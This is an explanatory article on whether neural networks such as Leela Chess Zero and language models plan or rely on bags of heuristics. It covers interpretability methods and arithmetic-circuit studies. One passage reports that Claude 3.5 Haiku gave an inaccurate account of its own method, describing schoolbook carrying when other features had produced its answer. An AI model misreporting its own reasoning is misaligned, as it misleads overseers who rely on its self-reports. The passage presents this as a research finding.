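# The bag-of-heuristics explanation of apparent planning in neural networks

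## The two explanations and the experiments that compare them

The bag-of-heuristics explanation is an account of how a neural network can appear to plan without planning. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Programmers don't write the network's rules themselves. An automatic training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training examples. Some trained networks can find combinations in chess, solve puzzles in which boxes have to reach marked squares, or write a line of verse that ends in a rhyme. A person who does such things usually thinks some steps ahead, and these networks may do something comparable. Alternatively, training may have given them many narrow associations between patterns and suitable responses, which are enough to produce the same behaviour. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability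 can record and alter a network's internal activity while it runs, so experiments can partly settle the question.

### One sacrifice, two explanations

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) includes a chess position where both explanations fit the network's choice of move. White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. This moves the pawn off the file in front of the black king, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The checkmate comes two moves after the sacrifice, counting each player's turn as one move. The network is the move-choosing part of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. It receives the position once and returns a probability for every legal move, with no separate program to try out continuations. It picks the knight move.

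Suppose first that the network plans. Its layers represent the knight move as a candidate, compute that Black must capture and that the rook then mates, and raise the knight move's score because it leads to mate. This computation uses general knowledge of how knights, pawns and rooks move and what counts as mate, so it would work equally well if the pieces were elsewhere.

Now suppose that the network doesn't work out any continuation. Its training games contained many positions with a cornered king, a queen covering the escape square and a rook with a clear route to the edge of the board, and in many of them a knight check on g6 was the right move. The weights now link that arrangement with that move, much as an experienced player finds a stock combination at a glance. Other associations count against the move, since a pawn can take the knight on g6, but the combined associations favour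 the sacrifice.

In the second explanation, a *heuristic* is a learned rule that responds to a limited pattern in the input and pushes the output towards answers that usually fit that pattern. A *bag of heuristics* is a large, unordered set of such rules whose effects add up to the network's answer. *Look-ahead* is the use of internal information about later steps in choosing the present one. *Planning* is look-ahead in which the network works out candidate later steps using reusable knowledge of what leads to what, and chooses the present step to suit them. A *unified planner* is a single mechanism that does this planning across contexts. Jenner and colleagues claim only that the chess network uses look-ahead. They did not test whether the network compares several lines of play.

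In an older use of the word, a "heuristic" can be part of look-ahead. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, defines a heuristic as "a domain-specific rule of thumb" and describes the classical chess program as a combination of two functions. One searches through moves and replies, and the other, a heuristic, estimates how good the resulting positions are. Finding heuristics in a network therefore does not rule out planning. The bag-of-heuristics explanation also claims that the heuristics lead from the current board to the current move without any calculation of consequences.

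The bag-of-heuristics explanation is deflationary, meaning that it accounts for an impressive capacity with simpler mechanisms than the capacity seemed to need. It accepts that the network reliably finds the winning move, but attributes this to a set of associations rather than a general ability. The difference matters most in unfamiliar cases, because knowledge of how pieces move applies to arrangements that never occurred in training, while associations help only where their patterns are present.

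Under the heuristic explanation, the network does more than look up memorised answers. A lookup table would store whole positions with their answers, so shifting an irrelevant pawn on the far side of the board would leave the network without an entry. A heuristic responds to only part of the board, so the pawn makes no difference, and the same heuristic can contribute in thousands of positions. A good bag of heuristics also finds the sacrifice far more often than random choice, which would find it about once in thirty attempts if White has thirty legal moves. Its errors cluster in positions where the usual signs are present but the usual outcome does not follow.

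Two studies from 2024 popularized the phrase "bag of heuristics". One examined Othello-GPT, a small network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, and suggested as a best guess that the network tracks the board with many independent rules. The other, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), concluded that language models do arithmetic "using neither robust algorithms nor memorization" but with a bag of heuristics. Neither task requires planning, because the answer to an arithmetic problem and the legality of a move depend on what the network has already been given. Bag-of-heuristics explanations of how networks play chess and write verse take the same form, but they need separate evidence.

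### Present, used, worked out

Discussions of planning in networks often conflate three claims: that information about a later step is present in the network's activity, that the network uses this information, and that the network produced it by working out consequences.

The presence of information about future outputs in a model's internal activity is the easiest kind of evidence to establish and the weakest evidence of planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. An observer could probably predict many of the model's future outputs from its internal activity, even though the task needs no planning.

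A model's activity can also contain information that the model doesn't use. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied language models completing rhyming couplets. In the larger models of all three families they tested, they could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break, before the second line begins. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. Only one model, Gemma-3-27B, switched its rhyme to match. The others kept relying on the last word of the first line.

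Even information that affects the output may not determine it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found chess puzzles in which Leela's middle layers arrive at the winning move, partly through look-ahead, but its last layers override it.

The claim about working-out is stronger than the other two. Suppose one association in the chess network links "cornered king, covered escape square, free rook" with "a rook will land on h4", and a later association links "a rook will land on h4" with the knight move. The network then looks ahead, because it holds and uses information about a later step, but it has not worked anything out. Published definitions of planning in language models mostly do not draw this distinction. Hanna and Ameisen require that an internal representation of a coming word causes the model to produce that word and also shapes the text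 leading up to it. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, require that suppressing such a representation changes the next word, changes at least one word in between and removes the target word. These are strict tests of whether the model uses the representation, but a model could pass them with a target word that came from a familiar association, so a positive result does not settle whether the model planned in the stronger sense.

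### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks in this debate are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and the 64 squares of the board in Leela. For each token, the network keeps a vector (a list of numbers) as its *running state*, which researchers call the residual stream. The network is a stack of layers, fifteen in Leela, and each layer computes something from the running state and adds the result back in. The state after any layer therefore equals the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

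*Attention heads* and *neurons* do the adding. Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head assigns a weight to every token it can draw on and copies over a transformed mixture of their states. In a language model, a head can draw only on the current token and earlier ones, while in Leela it can draw on any square. Neurons work on one token at a time. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a neuron as a pair of weight vectors, k and v. The neuron's activation is a = σ(k · x), where x is the running state and σ is a simple non-linear function, and the neuron adds a times v to the state. So k determines which pattern activates the neuron and v determines what it adds.

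The network converts the final state into an *output score* for each possible answer, then converts the scores into probabilities. In a language model, a word's score is, apart from some rescaling, the dot product of the final state and a fixed vector for that word. Since the final state is a sum, the score is also a sum, with one contribution from every head and every neuron.

This is why describing the process as pushes that add up fits transformers so well, but the fit by itself isn't evidence for heuristics, because a planner inside a transformer would also deliver its result by adding vectors to the running state. The two explanations differ on whether the pushes are based on patterns in the input or on consequences the network has already worked out. Jenner and colleagues do mention evidence that networks of this additive type tend to pool the results of many shallow computations, which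 gives the heuristic explanation some initial plausibility.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for *features*, which are directions or patterns in a network's activity that represent a recognisable property, such as "ends in 5" or "rabbit". A *circuit* is the subset of a network's parts that performs a given task.

### Four experiments on two toy networks

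Two invented networks make the methods easier to compare. Both take the sacrifice position as input and score only two moves, the knight sacrifice and a quiet queen move whose score is always 2.

In the *pattern network*, three neurons change the score of the knight move. A cornered-king neuron adds 2 when the black king is on h8 with its escape square covered. A free-rook neuron adds 2 when a white rook can reach h4 and no black piece guards that square. A loose-knight neuron subtracts 1 when a pawn can take the knight. The total is 3, and the network plays the sacrifice.

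The *planning network* contains general rules for how pieces move. Its early layers simulate the knight move, the capture and the rook move, detect that the result is mate, and write a "mate on h4" feature into the running state at h4. An attention head carries this feature to g6, where it adds 4 to the score of the knight move. Losing the knight subtracts 1, so the total is again 3.

The second board adds a black bishop that guards h4 and could take the rook. The free-rook neuron no longer activates, and the pattern network's score for the sacrifice drops to 1. The planning network finds no mate, and its score drops to −1. Both networks now choose the queen move. Because they choose the same move as each other on both boards, these moves can't be used to tell them apart.

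**Probing.** A *probe* is a small classifier that an experimenter trains to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. Here it might learn to classify positions by whether White can mate with a rook on h4. It succeeds on the planning network by picking up the mate feature. It can also do well on the pattern network, because the cornered-king and free-rook neurons tend to be active together in the positions where White has this mate. A probe can show that information is available at some place in the network, but not that the network uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, reports that researchers commonly prefer simple linear probes because a more complex one may infer things that play no part in the network's own computation.

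The other methods are *interventions*, in which the experimenter changes the internal activity and watches the output. According to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), observation can reveal what a model represents, but finding out what it uses requires an intervention.

**Activation patching** replaces part of a network's activity on one input with its activity on another. In the pattern network, inserting the free-rook neuron's activation from the board with the bishop into a run on the original board lowers the sacrifice's score from 3 to 1. In the planning network, doing the same with the state at h4, after the early layers have finished, lowers the score to −1. Inserting activity from the original board into a run on the board with the bishop brings the sacrifice back. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that breaking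 the behaviour shows the patched activity was necessary for it, while restoring the behaviour shows the activity was sufficient given the rest of the network's activity. Neither result implies the other.

The result also depends on the choice of boards. Black's king is in the corner on both boards, so the cornered-king neuron has the same activation in both runs and patching it changes nothing, even though it contributes 2 points to the score. Patching can show that a particular difference between two inputs affects the output through a particular part of the network, but not how the network computed the activations there.

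**Ablation** removes a part's contribution by replacing it with zero or with its average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda mildly prefer the average, since zero has no special meaning for a network. Setting the cornered-king neuron to zero lowers the pattern network's score from 3 to 1, so ablation identifies the neuron that patching missed. Setting the planning network's attention head to zero changes its score to −1. Ablation can show that a behaviour depends on a part, but not what the part computes. A null result is only weak evidence that the behaviour doesn't depend on the part, because another part may compensate.

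Experimenters also ablate everything except a proposed circuit. The share of the network's performance that remains is the circuit's *faithfulness*. If the whole network solves 90 positions out of 100, the circuit alone solves 81, and a network with every part ablated solves none, the faithfulness is 0.9. High faithfulness means the experimenter has found most of the parts that matter, but those parts may form either a planner or a collection of heuristics.

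**Steering** adds or strengthens a chosen feature. On the board with the bishop, adding the "mate on h4" feature makes the planning network play a sacrifice that now just loses a knight. Strengthening the free-rook neuron makes the pattern network play the same move. Steering can show that a direction in the network's activity can push the output a certain way, but not that the network ordinarily relies on that direction. Barez and colleagues make the related point that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request need not be the model's only or complete representation of refusal. Steering can also damage the output. Nainani and colleagues, who steer by subtracting features, exclude cases where the text turns to nonsense, because it is then hard to tell whether they removed a plan or broke the output.

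All four methods give much the same results on the two toy networks, because both networks contain information about h4 and use it. The networks differ when the position is reflected, so that the king is on a8, the knight moves to b6 and the rook later moves to a4. The planning network still plays the sacrifice, using the same rules and the same attention head. The pattern network has no neurons for that side of the board, so it plays the queen move instead. More training might add such neurons, but they would be separate from the old ones, and ablating the old ones would not affect the sacrifice on the reflected board.

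*Causal abstraction* is the formal version of this comparison. The researcher writes the planning hypothesis as a small algorithm with named variables, here the candidate move, the forced reply and whether mate follows, and matches each variable to some part of the network's activity. If the algorithm correctly predicts what happens when the researcher changes those parts, it is a causal abstraction of the network. A wrong prediction is evidence against that algorithm under that matching, but the network might still plan in a different way. The strength of the evidence from correct predictions depends on the range of positions tested. If the researcher matched "mate follows" to the free-rook neuron, the algorithm would predict the pattern network's move correctly every time on the original board and the board with the bishop, but on the reflected board it would predict a sacrifice that the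 network never plays.

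## Arithmetic in language models, studied neuron by neuron

A subtraction such as 226 − 68 requires no planning, but it is better suited to neuron-by-neuron study than chess or verse because experimenters can run a model on every pair of numbers in a range and map exactly when each neuron is active. Nikankin and colleagues did this in four language models, and several later studies have extended or challenged their results.

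### From a whole model to 200 neurons per layer

The four models were Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. None had received extra training on arithmetic. Every prompt consisted of a number from 0 to 300, one of the four basic operators, a second number and an equals sign. The researchers kept only prompts whose answer was a single token, so the model had to produce the whole answer in one pass, without writing out any working. Llama3-8B, the subject of the main analysis, got 97% of the additions right, 96% of the subtractions, 84% of the multiplications and 92% of the divisions. Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J got only 30% and 23% of the additions right.

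Nikankin and colleagues looked for the arithmetic circuit with activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", whose answer r is 158. They then replaced the output of one attention head, or of one layer's whole block of neurons, with its output on an unrelated prompt such as "21 + 17 =", whose answer r′ is 38. They scored the effect as

E = ½ [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

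where P is a probability before the patch and P\* the probability after it. If the patch halves the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4, the second term is 1. If it also triples the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03, the first term is 2, and E is 1.5. Ratios like these can exaggerate changes in very small probabilities, but the most important components stayed the same when the researchers used raw output scores instead.

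The patching results suggest that three attention heads matter for all four operations. One copies information about the first number to the equals sign, and the other two do the same for the second number and the operator. They also suggest that, from about the middle of the network onwards, neurons at the equals sign raise the score of the correct answer. A linear probe can read the answer accurately only at that position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

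To check the circuit, the researchers replaced the activity of each component outside it with that component's average over all arithmetic prompts. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four operations. Faithfulness here is the output score of the right answer divided by the highest score of any token, rescaled so that the intact model gets 1 and a model with every part ablated gets 0. It can therefore be high even when the circuit's answer is wrong. For example, if the right answer scores 19 and a wrong one scores 20, the ratio before rescaling is still 0.95.

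Nikankin and colleagues patched single neurons in the later layers and found that few of them matter. The 200 neurons with the largest effects in each layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, are enough for high faithfulness when the rest are set to their average activations. Because the important neurons differ between operations, each operation was given its own circuit of 3,200 neurons across 16 layers. The circuits still overlap considerably. On average, 54% of the neurons in two operations' combined set belong to both circuits, so about 70% of the important neurons for one operation are typically important for another.

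### How 226 − 68 becomes 158

Neurons in the first layer respond to simple properties of each number. One is active for numbers above 100, such as 226, and another for numbers that end in 8, such as 68. Attention heads then carry information about both numbers to the equals sign, where neurons in later layers respond to more complex patterns.

Nikankin and colleagues call some of these later neurons *direct heuristics*. They respond to a pattern that involves both numbers, and the vector they add favours the answers that fit it. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons are *indirect heuristics*, which respond to only one of the two numbers, for instance when the first number is even. The fact that 226 is even does not favour any particular answer, so the vectors these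 neurons add often carry information for later layers to use.

Several rules, each with a weak effect, can together single out an answer that none of them identifies alone. The table below illustrates this with a made-up combination of three rules of the kinds the researchers found. Each rule adds one point to every number that fits it.

| Candidate answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 | Total |
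|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 152 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 128 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

No other number satisfies all three rules. In the model, many more neurons contribute with unequal strengths, and the answer is the token with the highest total.

### Sorting the neurons into types

Nikankin and colleagues inspected the activity maps and listed the heuristic types by hand. A *range* heuristic responds when a number lies in a certain interval, a *modulo* heuristic when it leaves a certain remainder, and a *pattern* heuristic when it has certain digits in certain places. In all three, the number can be either operand or the result. Another type responds when the two operands are identical, and the last, used only for division, favours a small set of unrelated results.

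An automatic procedure then compared each important neuron with each possible heuristic. For example, if k prompts have a result between 150 and 180, the procedure takes the k prompts on which the neuron is most active and counts how many have a result in that range. If at least 60% do, the neuron counts as implementing the heuristic for that range. For direct heuristics, the procedure ranks prompts by the neuron's activity multiplied by how strongly the neuron favours the correct answer. One neuron can implement several heuristics. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation implement at least one.

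The 60% threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. Few prompts have a result in a narrow range, so a 60% overlap with that kind of rule is very unlikely to arise by chance. But half of all numbers are even, so a neuron unrelated to parity would still overlap with the rule "the first number is even" on about half of the prompts. Each neuron also has many chances to match some rule, since the modulo type alone allows 83 combinations of divisor and remainder for each number. The researchers chose the threshold by estimating false matches by hand, because there was no independent record of what each neuron does. The 91% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often unrelated neurons would pass the same test. Removing the neurons gives better evidence that the labels mean something.

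### Knockouts, training and errors

In one knockout experiment, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one heuristic at a time to zero. For each heuristic, they tested the model on 100 prompts that fit it and 100 that did not, all of which the model had previously answered correctly. Accuracy on the fitting prompts fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on the other prompts fell less.

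The model therefore still solved about two thirds of the sums that a missing heuristic should have helped with. The researchers explain that some neurons don't respond to every prompt their label covers, and that several heuristics support each sum, so the others can compensate. A bag of heuristics should have this redundancy, but it makes the account hard to refute with this experiment, because a large drop in accuracy would show that the heuristic matters, while a small drop could be attributed to compensation by the others.

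Another knockout experiment reduced this problem by removing several heuristics at once. For each prompt, the researchers used the two numbers and the correct answer to identify which heuristics should apply, then ablated the neurons that best matched them. In all four models, accuracy fell much further than when they ablated the same number of neurons from heuristics that should not apply. The labels, though loose, therefore predict which neurons the model relies on for a given prompt.

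The researchers also asked whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism during training. They used Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies from many stages of training, and examined it every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At each stage, the neurons that would remain at the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. Ablating 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero throughout, which suggests that a separate mechanism contributed little at those stages. However, even the fully trained Pythia-6.9B gets only 4% of subtractions right, and a model that subtracts well may develop differently.

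Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from Llama3-8B and found that the prompts with wrong answers had more matching heuristic neurons on average. This is awkward for the theory, because a model that answers by adding up heuristics might be expected to fail on sums that too few heuristics cover. However, the heuristic neurons' total contribution to the right answer's score was slightly higher for the prompts that the model got right. They concluded that the model fails because its heuristics promote the right answer too weakly, not because it has too few of them.

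That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The model's choice depends on how the right answer scores relative to other answers, so one would also need to know how strongly the same neurons promoted the wrong answer. The result also suggests that counting labels is a poor guide to what the neurons do, because a neuron can match a rule on 60% of the relevant prompts but be inactive, or push the output in an unhelpful direction, on the prompt in question.

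### Could the heuristics be parts of an algorithm?

The knockouts show that these neurons help produce the answers and that different sums depend on different neurons. They don't rule out an algorithm, because schoolbook addition also draws on different facts for different sums. Suppose a network had one group of neurons for 7 + 1 in the units column and another for 4 + 3 in the tens column. Knocking out the first group would damage only the sums with 7 + 1 in the units column, which would look just like removing a heuristic.

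Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found evidence for this kind of organisation. They selected neurons whose activity distinguished between different digit sums in the units, tens or hundreds column, and then patched one group at a time. In their example, the model is computing 347 + 231 = 578, and they replace the activity of the units neurons with their activity from 261 + 512 = 773. If the columns are independent, the model should answer 573, with only the last digit changed. In Llama 3 8B, patching produced exactly the predicted answer in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

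Baeumel and colleagues plotted the activity of individual neurons in these groups and found patterns like those on the list of heuristics. A neuron active for results between 900 and 999 belonged to the hundreds group, and a neuron active for even results belonged to the units group. They suggest that heuristic neurons may be fragments of digit-by-digit circuits. On this view, both studies describe the same neurons, but one examines them individually and the other in groups.

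This reinterpretation also has limits. The digit groups contain about 60% of a layer's neurons on average, so the patches replace much of what the layer does. The groups also don't handle carrying. When a patch to the units column should have carried a 1 into the tens, the tens digit mostly stayed the same, so some other part of the model must handle carries. Finally, some of the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found don't correspond to any one column. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result is a multiple of 8, which can't be determined from a single digit.

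A deeper gap is that a neuron's activity map shows when the neuron is active but not how it and the layers before it produce that response. A neuron that responds when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, for example, needs information about the difference between the two numbers, so part of the subtraction must take place in that neuron or before it. The Clock algorithm, in which the model places numbers on a helix and adds them by rotation, is an attempt to explain this missing step. Both kinds of explanation may be correct. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which tests candidate explanations by how well they predict a model's behaviour, also allows that heuristic and exact computation may exist side by side in one model.

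The choice of prompts matters too, because a sum of two numbers needs no intermediate total. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) note that Nikankin and colleagues tested only such sums, and they extend the question to three numbers, as in 42 + 20 − 15. Llama-3-8B gets 99.4% of three-number additions right in a single pass. It could, for example, add the first two numbers at the second number's token and store the total there until it processes the third. To test this, Mamidanna and colleagues prevented the tokens from exchanging information until about halfway through the network, then let only the last token receive it, for two layers. Performance on these additions hardly suffered. All the necessary calculation can therefore take place at the last token in the second half of the network, which is also where the heuristic neurons are. It is still not known whether those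 neurons form an intermediate total.

### A reusable "6 plus 9"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced such steps in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. They trained a substitute for the model's neurons made up of 30 million features, mapped which features influenced which others on a given prompt, and tested the resulting hypotheses by intervening on the original model. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, so their cases show what the model can do but not how often it does it.

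Given 36 + 59, Haiku works along two paths at the same time. On the approximate path, a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 activates a feature for a sum near 92. On the last-digit path, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for a sum that ends in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got its answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The answer had come from the approximate and last-digit features, so a model's own description of its method is poor evidence about the mechanism.

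The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in text that contains no written sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a table of costs that rise in regular steps, and in a list of astronomical measurements where a period that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. They also found it in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

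A feature with so many uses is hard to describe as context-specific. It covers only one pair of digits, but it is not tied to any kind of text. The citation doesn't contain the number 1959, so the model must supply it from what it has learned about the journal before the feature can help with the addition. The model can also use the feature's output in more than one way. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9, but they also supply the 9 for a multiplication that yields 27. This resembles an entry in a general addition table more than a response to a familiar situation.

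That weakens the contrast between heuristics and reusable knowledge on which the debate about planning relies. People also memorise single-digit sums, and they combine them with the schoolbook method to add larger numbers. Narrow associations could supply a planner's knowledge of what leads to what, if they work wherever they are needed and the model can feed the result of one into another. "Bag" is then the more contentious part of "bag of heuristics", because it implies that the parts are not ordered in this way.

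Llama-3.1-8B shows ordered steps more clearly. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked it questions such as which month comes six months after August. They found that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later converts that to February. When they copied the relevant activity from a question about months into an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never named a month.

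Just 28 neurons in layer 18 do much of the adding for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on plain additions from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that layer to zero cut it only to 86%. Individually, these neurons look like heuristics. For instance, one responds to odd sums, and without it and its counterpart for even sums, the model shifts towards neighbouring wrong answers. Together, the 28 neurons form a general adding device within a longer procedure. Part of the evidence is weak because the researchers had to magnify the device's signals to many times their natural strength to steer the model's answers, according to *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from Goodfire, the company behind the study.

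### The same neurons in symbols, code and words

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026), Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested whether the heuristic neurons depend on how a problem is presented. They gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, as Python code and as word problems, and ranked the important neurons separately for each format. The three rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format.

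Llama-3-8B added and subtracted nearly as well when averages replaced all the late-layer neurons except the shared ones. Removing the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while removing equally many random ones had little effect. These tests left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so they concern only the last stage of the calculation. The earlier stages, where the model extracts two numbers and an operation from a story or a line of code, could still differ between formats.

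The researchers then took calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons at the final token from the successful run into the failed one. Copying activity from code or word problems to symbols, with sets drawn from about the top 50 neurons per layer, corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication. For division, activity from word problems corrected about 90% of the failures, but activity from code was less reliable. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost nothing.

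Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit, not from the use of a different circuit. The transfer shows that the late neurons use a common code, since activity from a word problem has the right effect in a symbolic sum. It is weaker evidence of how the model calculates, because the successful run may already have worked out the answer by that point. The copied activity would then contain the result, whether heuristics or an exact method had produced it.

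The results for labels are more mixed. Naganna and colleagues sorted the shared neurons with the same procedure and 60% threshold as the original study. In Llama-3-8B, only 30.6% of the neurons received exactly the same set of heuristic types in all three formats, averaged over the four operations. Addition had the highest share, at 53.9%, compared with about 5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. Partial agreement was much higher, with an average overlap of 0.75 between the types a neuron received in any two formats. The labels capture something real, but many change with the format. Either the neurons' roles shift somewhat between formats, or the sorting procedure is too noisy to identify those roles reliably. In both cases, treating each neuron as one fixed rule is an oversimplification.

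Nikankin and colleagues suggested that better mathematical ability may require fundamental changes to training and architecture, not just later adjustments such as steering. Their arithmetic prompts require the model to answer in a single pass, whereas the language models that helped to prove open mathematical conjectures in 2026 could write down intermediate results and build on them over many passes. The limits of a bag of heuristics in a single pass therefore need not apply to long written reasoning.

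## Arithmetic in the same models, studied through number representations

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Nikankin and colleagues. They concluded that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B all add with an algorithm called Clock, which treats numbers as positions on circles. Nikankin and colleagues also studied the first two models, along with Llama3-8B, a close relative of the third. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a later study of addition in Llama, presents the two findings as opposing views. But Nikankin and colleagues started by recording when each neuron is active, while Kantamneni and Tegmark started by asking how the running state represents a number.

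The number-representation study also gave the models an easier task than the heuristics study did. Every prompt asked for the sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, usually after the instruction "Output ONLY a number." GPT-J got 80.5% of these sums right and Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, both far more than in the heuristics study, which used larger numbers and no instruction. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

### Numbers on a helix

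Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and looked for regularities in the running state after the first layer. For numbers below 100, one part of the state grows steadily with the number. Other parts rise and fall in waves, most strongly with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The researchers combined these parts in one formula and added a wave with period 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10:

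helix(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

B(a) is a list of nine numbers, and C is a matrix, fitted to the model's activity, that turns the list into a vector in the running state. Each pair of cosine and sine places the number on a circle. On the circle with period 10, each increase of 1 is a turn of 36°, so 36 and 86 both lie at 216°. The circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and the circle with period 100 gives a number's place within its hundred. The first entry, a itself, stretches the circles into a helix, so numbers at the same point on every circle still have different representations.

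The waves alone are weak evidence that a model calculates with them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on identical text. The LSTM had the stronger wave with period 10, but a linear probe did no better than chance at identifying a number's last digit from the LSTM's representations, while it did well with the transformer's.

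Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix with activation patching. They ran GPT-J on one sum and then on another that differed only in its first number. In the second run, they replaced the state at the first number's token and measured how much the output score of the first sum's answer rose. Inserting the actual state from the first run raised it by 8.34 at the most effective layer, and inserting only the helix's approximation of that state raised it by 7.21. A nine-dimensional approximation chosen to preserve as much of the variation between states as possible raised it by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no useful effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just anything.

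The helix thus captures most of the information about a number that GPT-J uses when it adds. It is less complete for other tasks, and did worse than the general-purpose summary on three of the five tested, including whole-number division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested a seemingly simpler way to represent numbers, as positions on a straight line that can be added to give the sum directly. Their line fitted GPT-J's number representations almost perfectly, but for answers below 100 it gave the right sum less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. On a long line, 94 and 95 are so close that a small error turns one into the other, whereas they are at opposite points on the circle with period 2.

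### The four steps of Clock

In GPT-J, the proposed algorithm has four steps:

1. The model represents each of the two numbers as a helix at that number's own token.
2. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies both helices to the last token.
3. Neurons in layers 14 to 18, with help from a few heads, combine the two helices into a helix for the sum.
4. Neurons in layers 19 to 27, again with a few heads, convert that helix into output scores.

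The sum 36 + 59, which Claude 3.5 Haiku solved along two paths, can be computed by adding angles. On the circle with period 10, 36 lies at 216° and 59 at 324°. These add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of every number that ends in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95.

The evidence for the second step comes from patching attention heads. Restoring 20 of GPT-J's 448 heads has about 84% of the effect of restoring them all. Eleven of the 20 mainly copy the helices of the two numbers, five pass the helix of the sum to the output, and four do some of both. For the third step, Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that a helix for the sum appears at the last token and affects the answer. At some layers, patching in this nine-dimensional helix works better than patching in a general-purpose summary with 27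 dimensions. The outputs of layers 14 to 18 increasingly resemble the helix and affect the answer mostly through later layers. From layer 19 on, the neurons act more directly on the output scores.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also examined single neurons. GPT-J can solve 80% of the prompts using only 4,587 of its neurons (about 1%), with averages replacing the rest. They fitted each neuron's input, k · x, with a combination of straight lines and waves in a, b and a + b, using only the four periods of the helix. When they replaced the neurons' real inputs with these fits, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance.

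That is a good result for a description that uses only 27 adjustable numbers to summarise each neuron's responses to 10,000 addition problems. But the fits include waves in a + b, so they show that a neuron responds to the sum without explaining how the sum became available to it.

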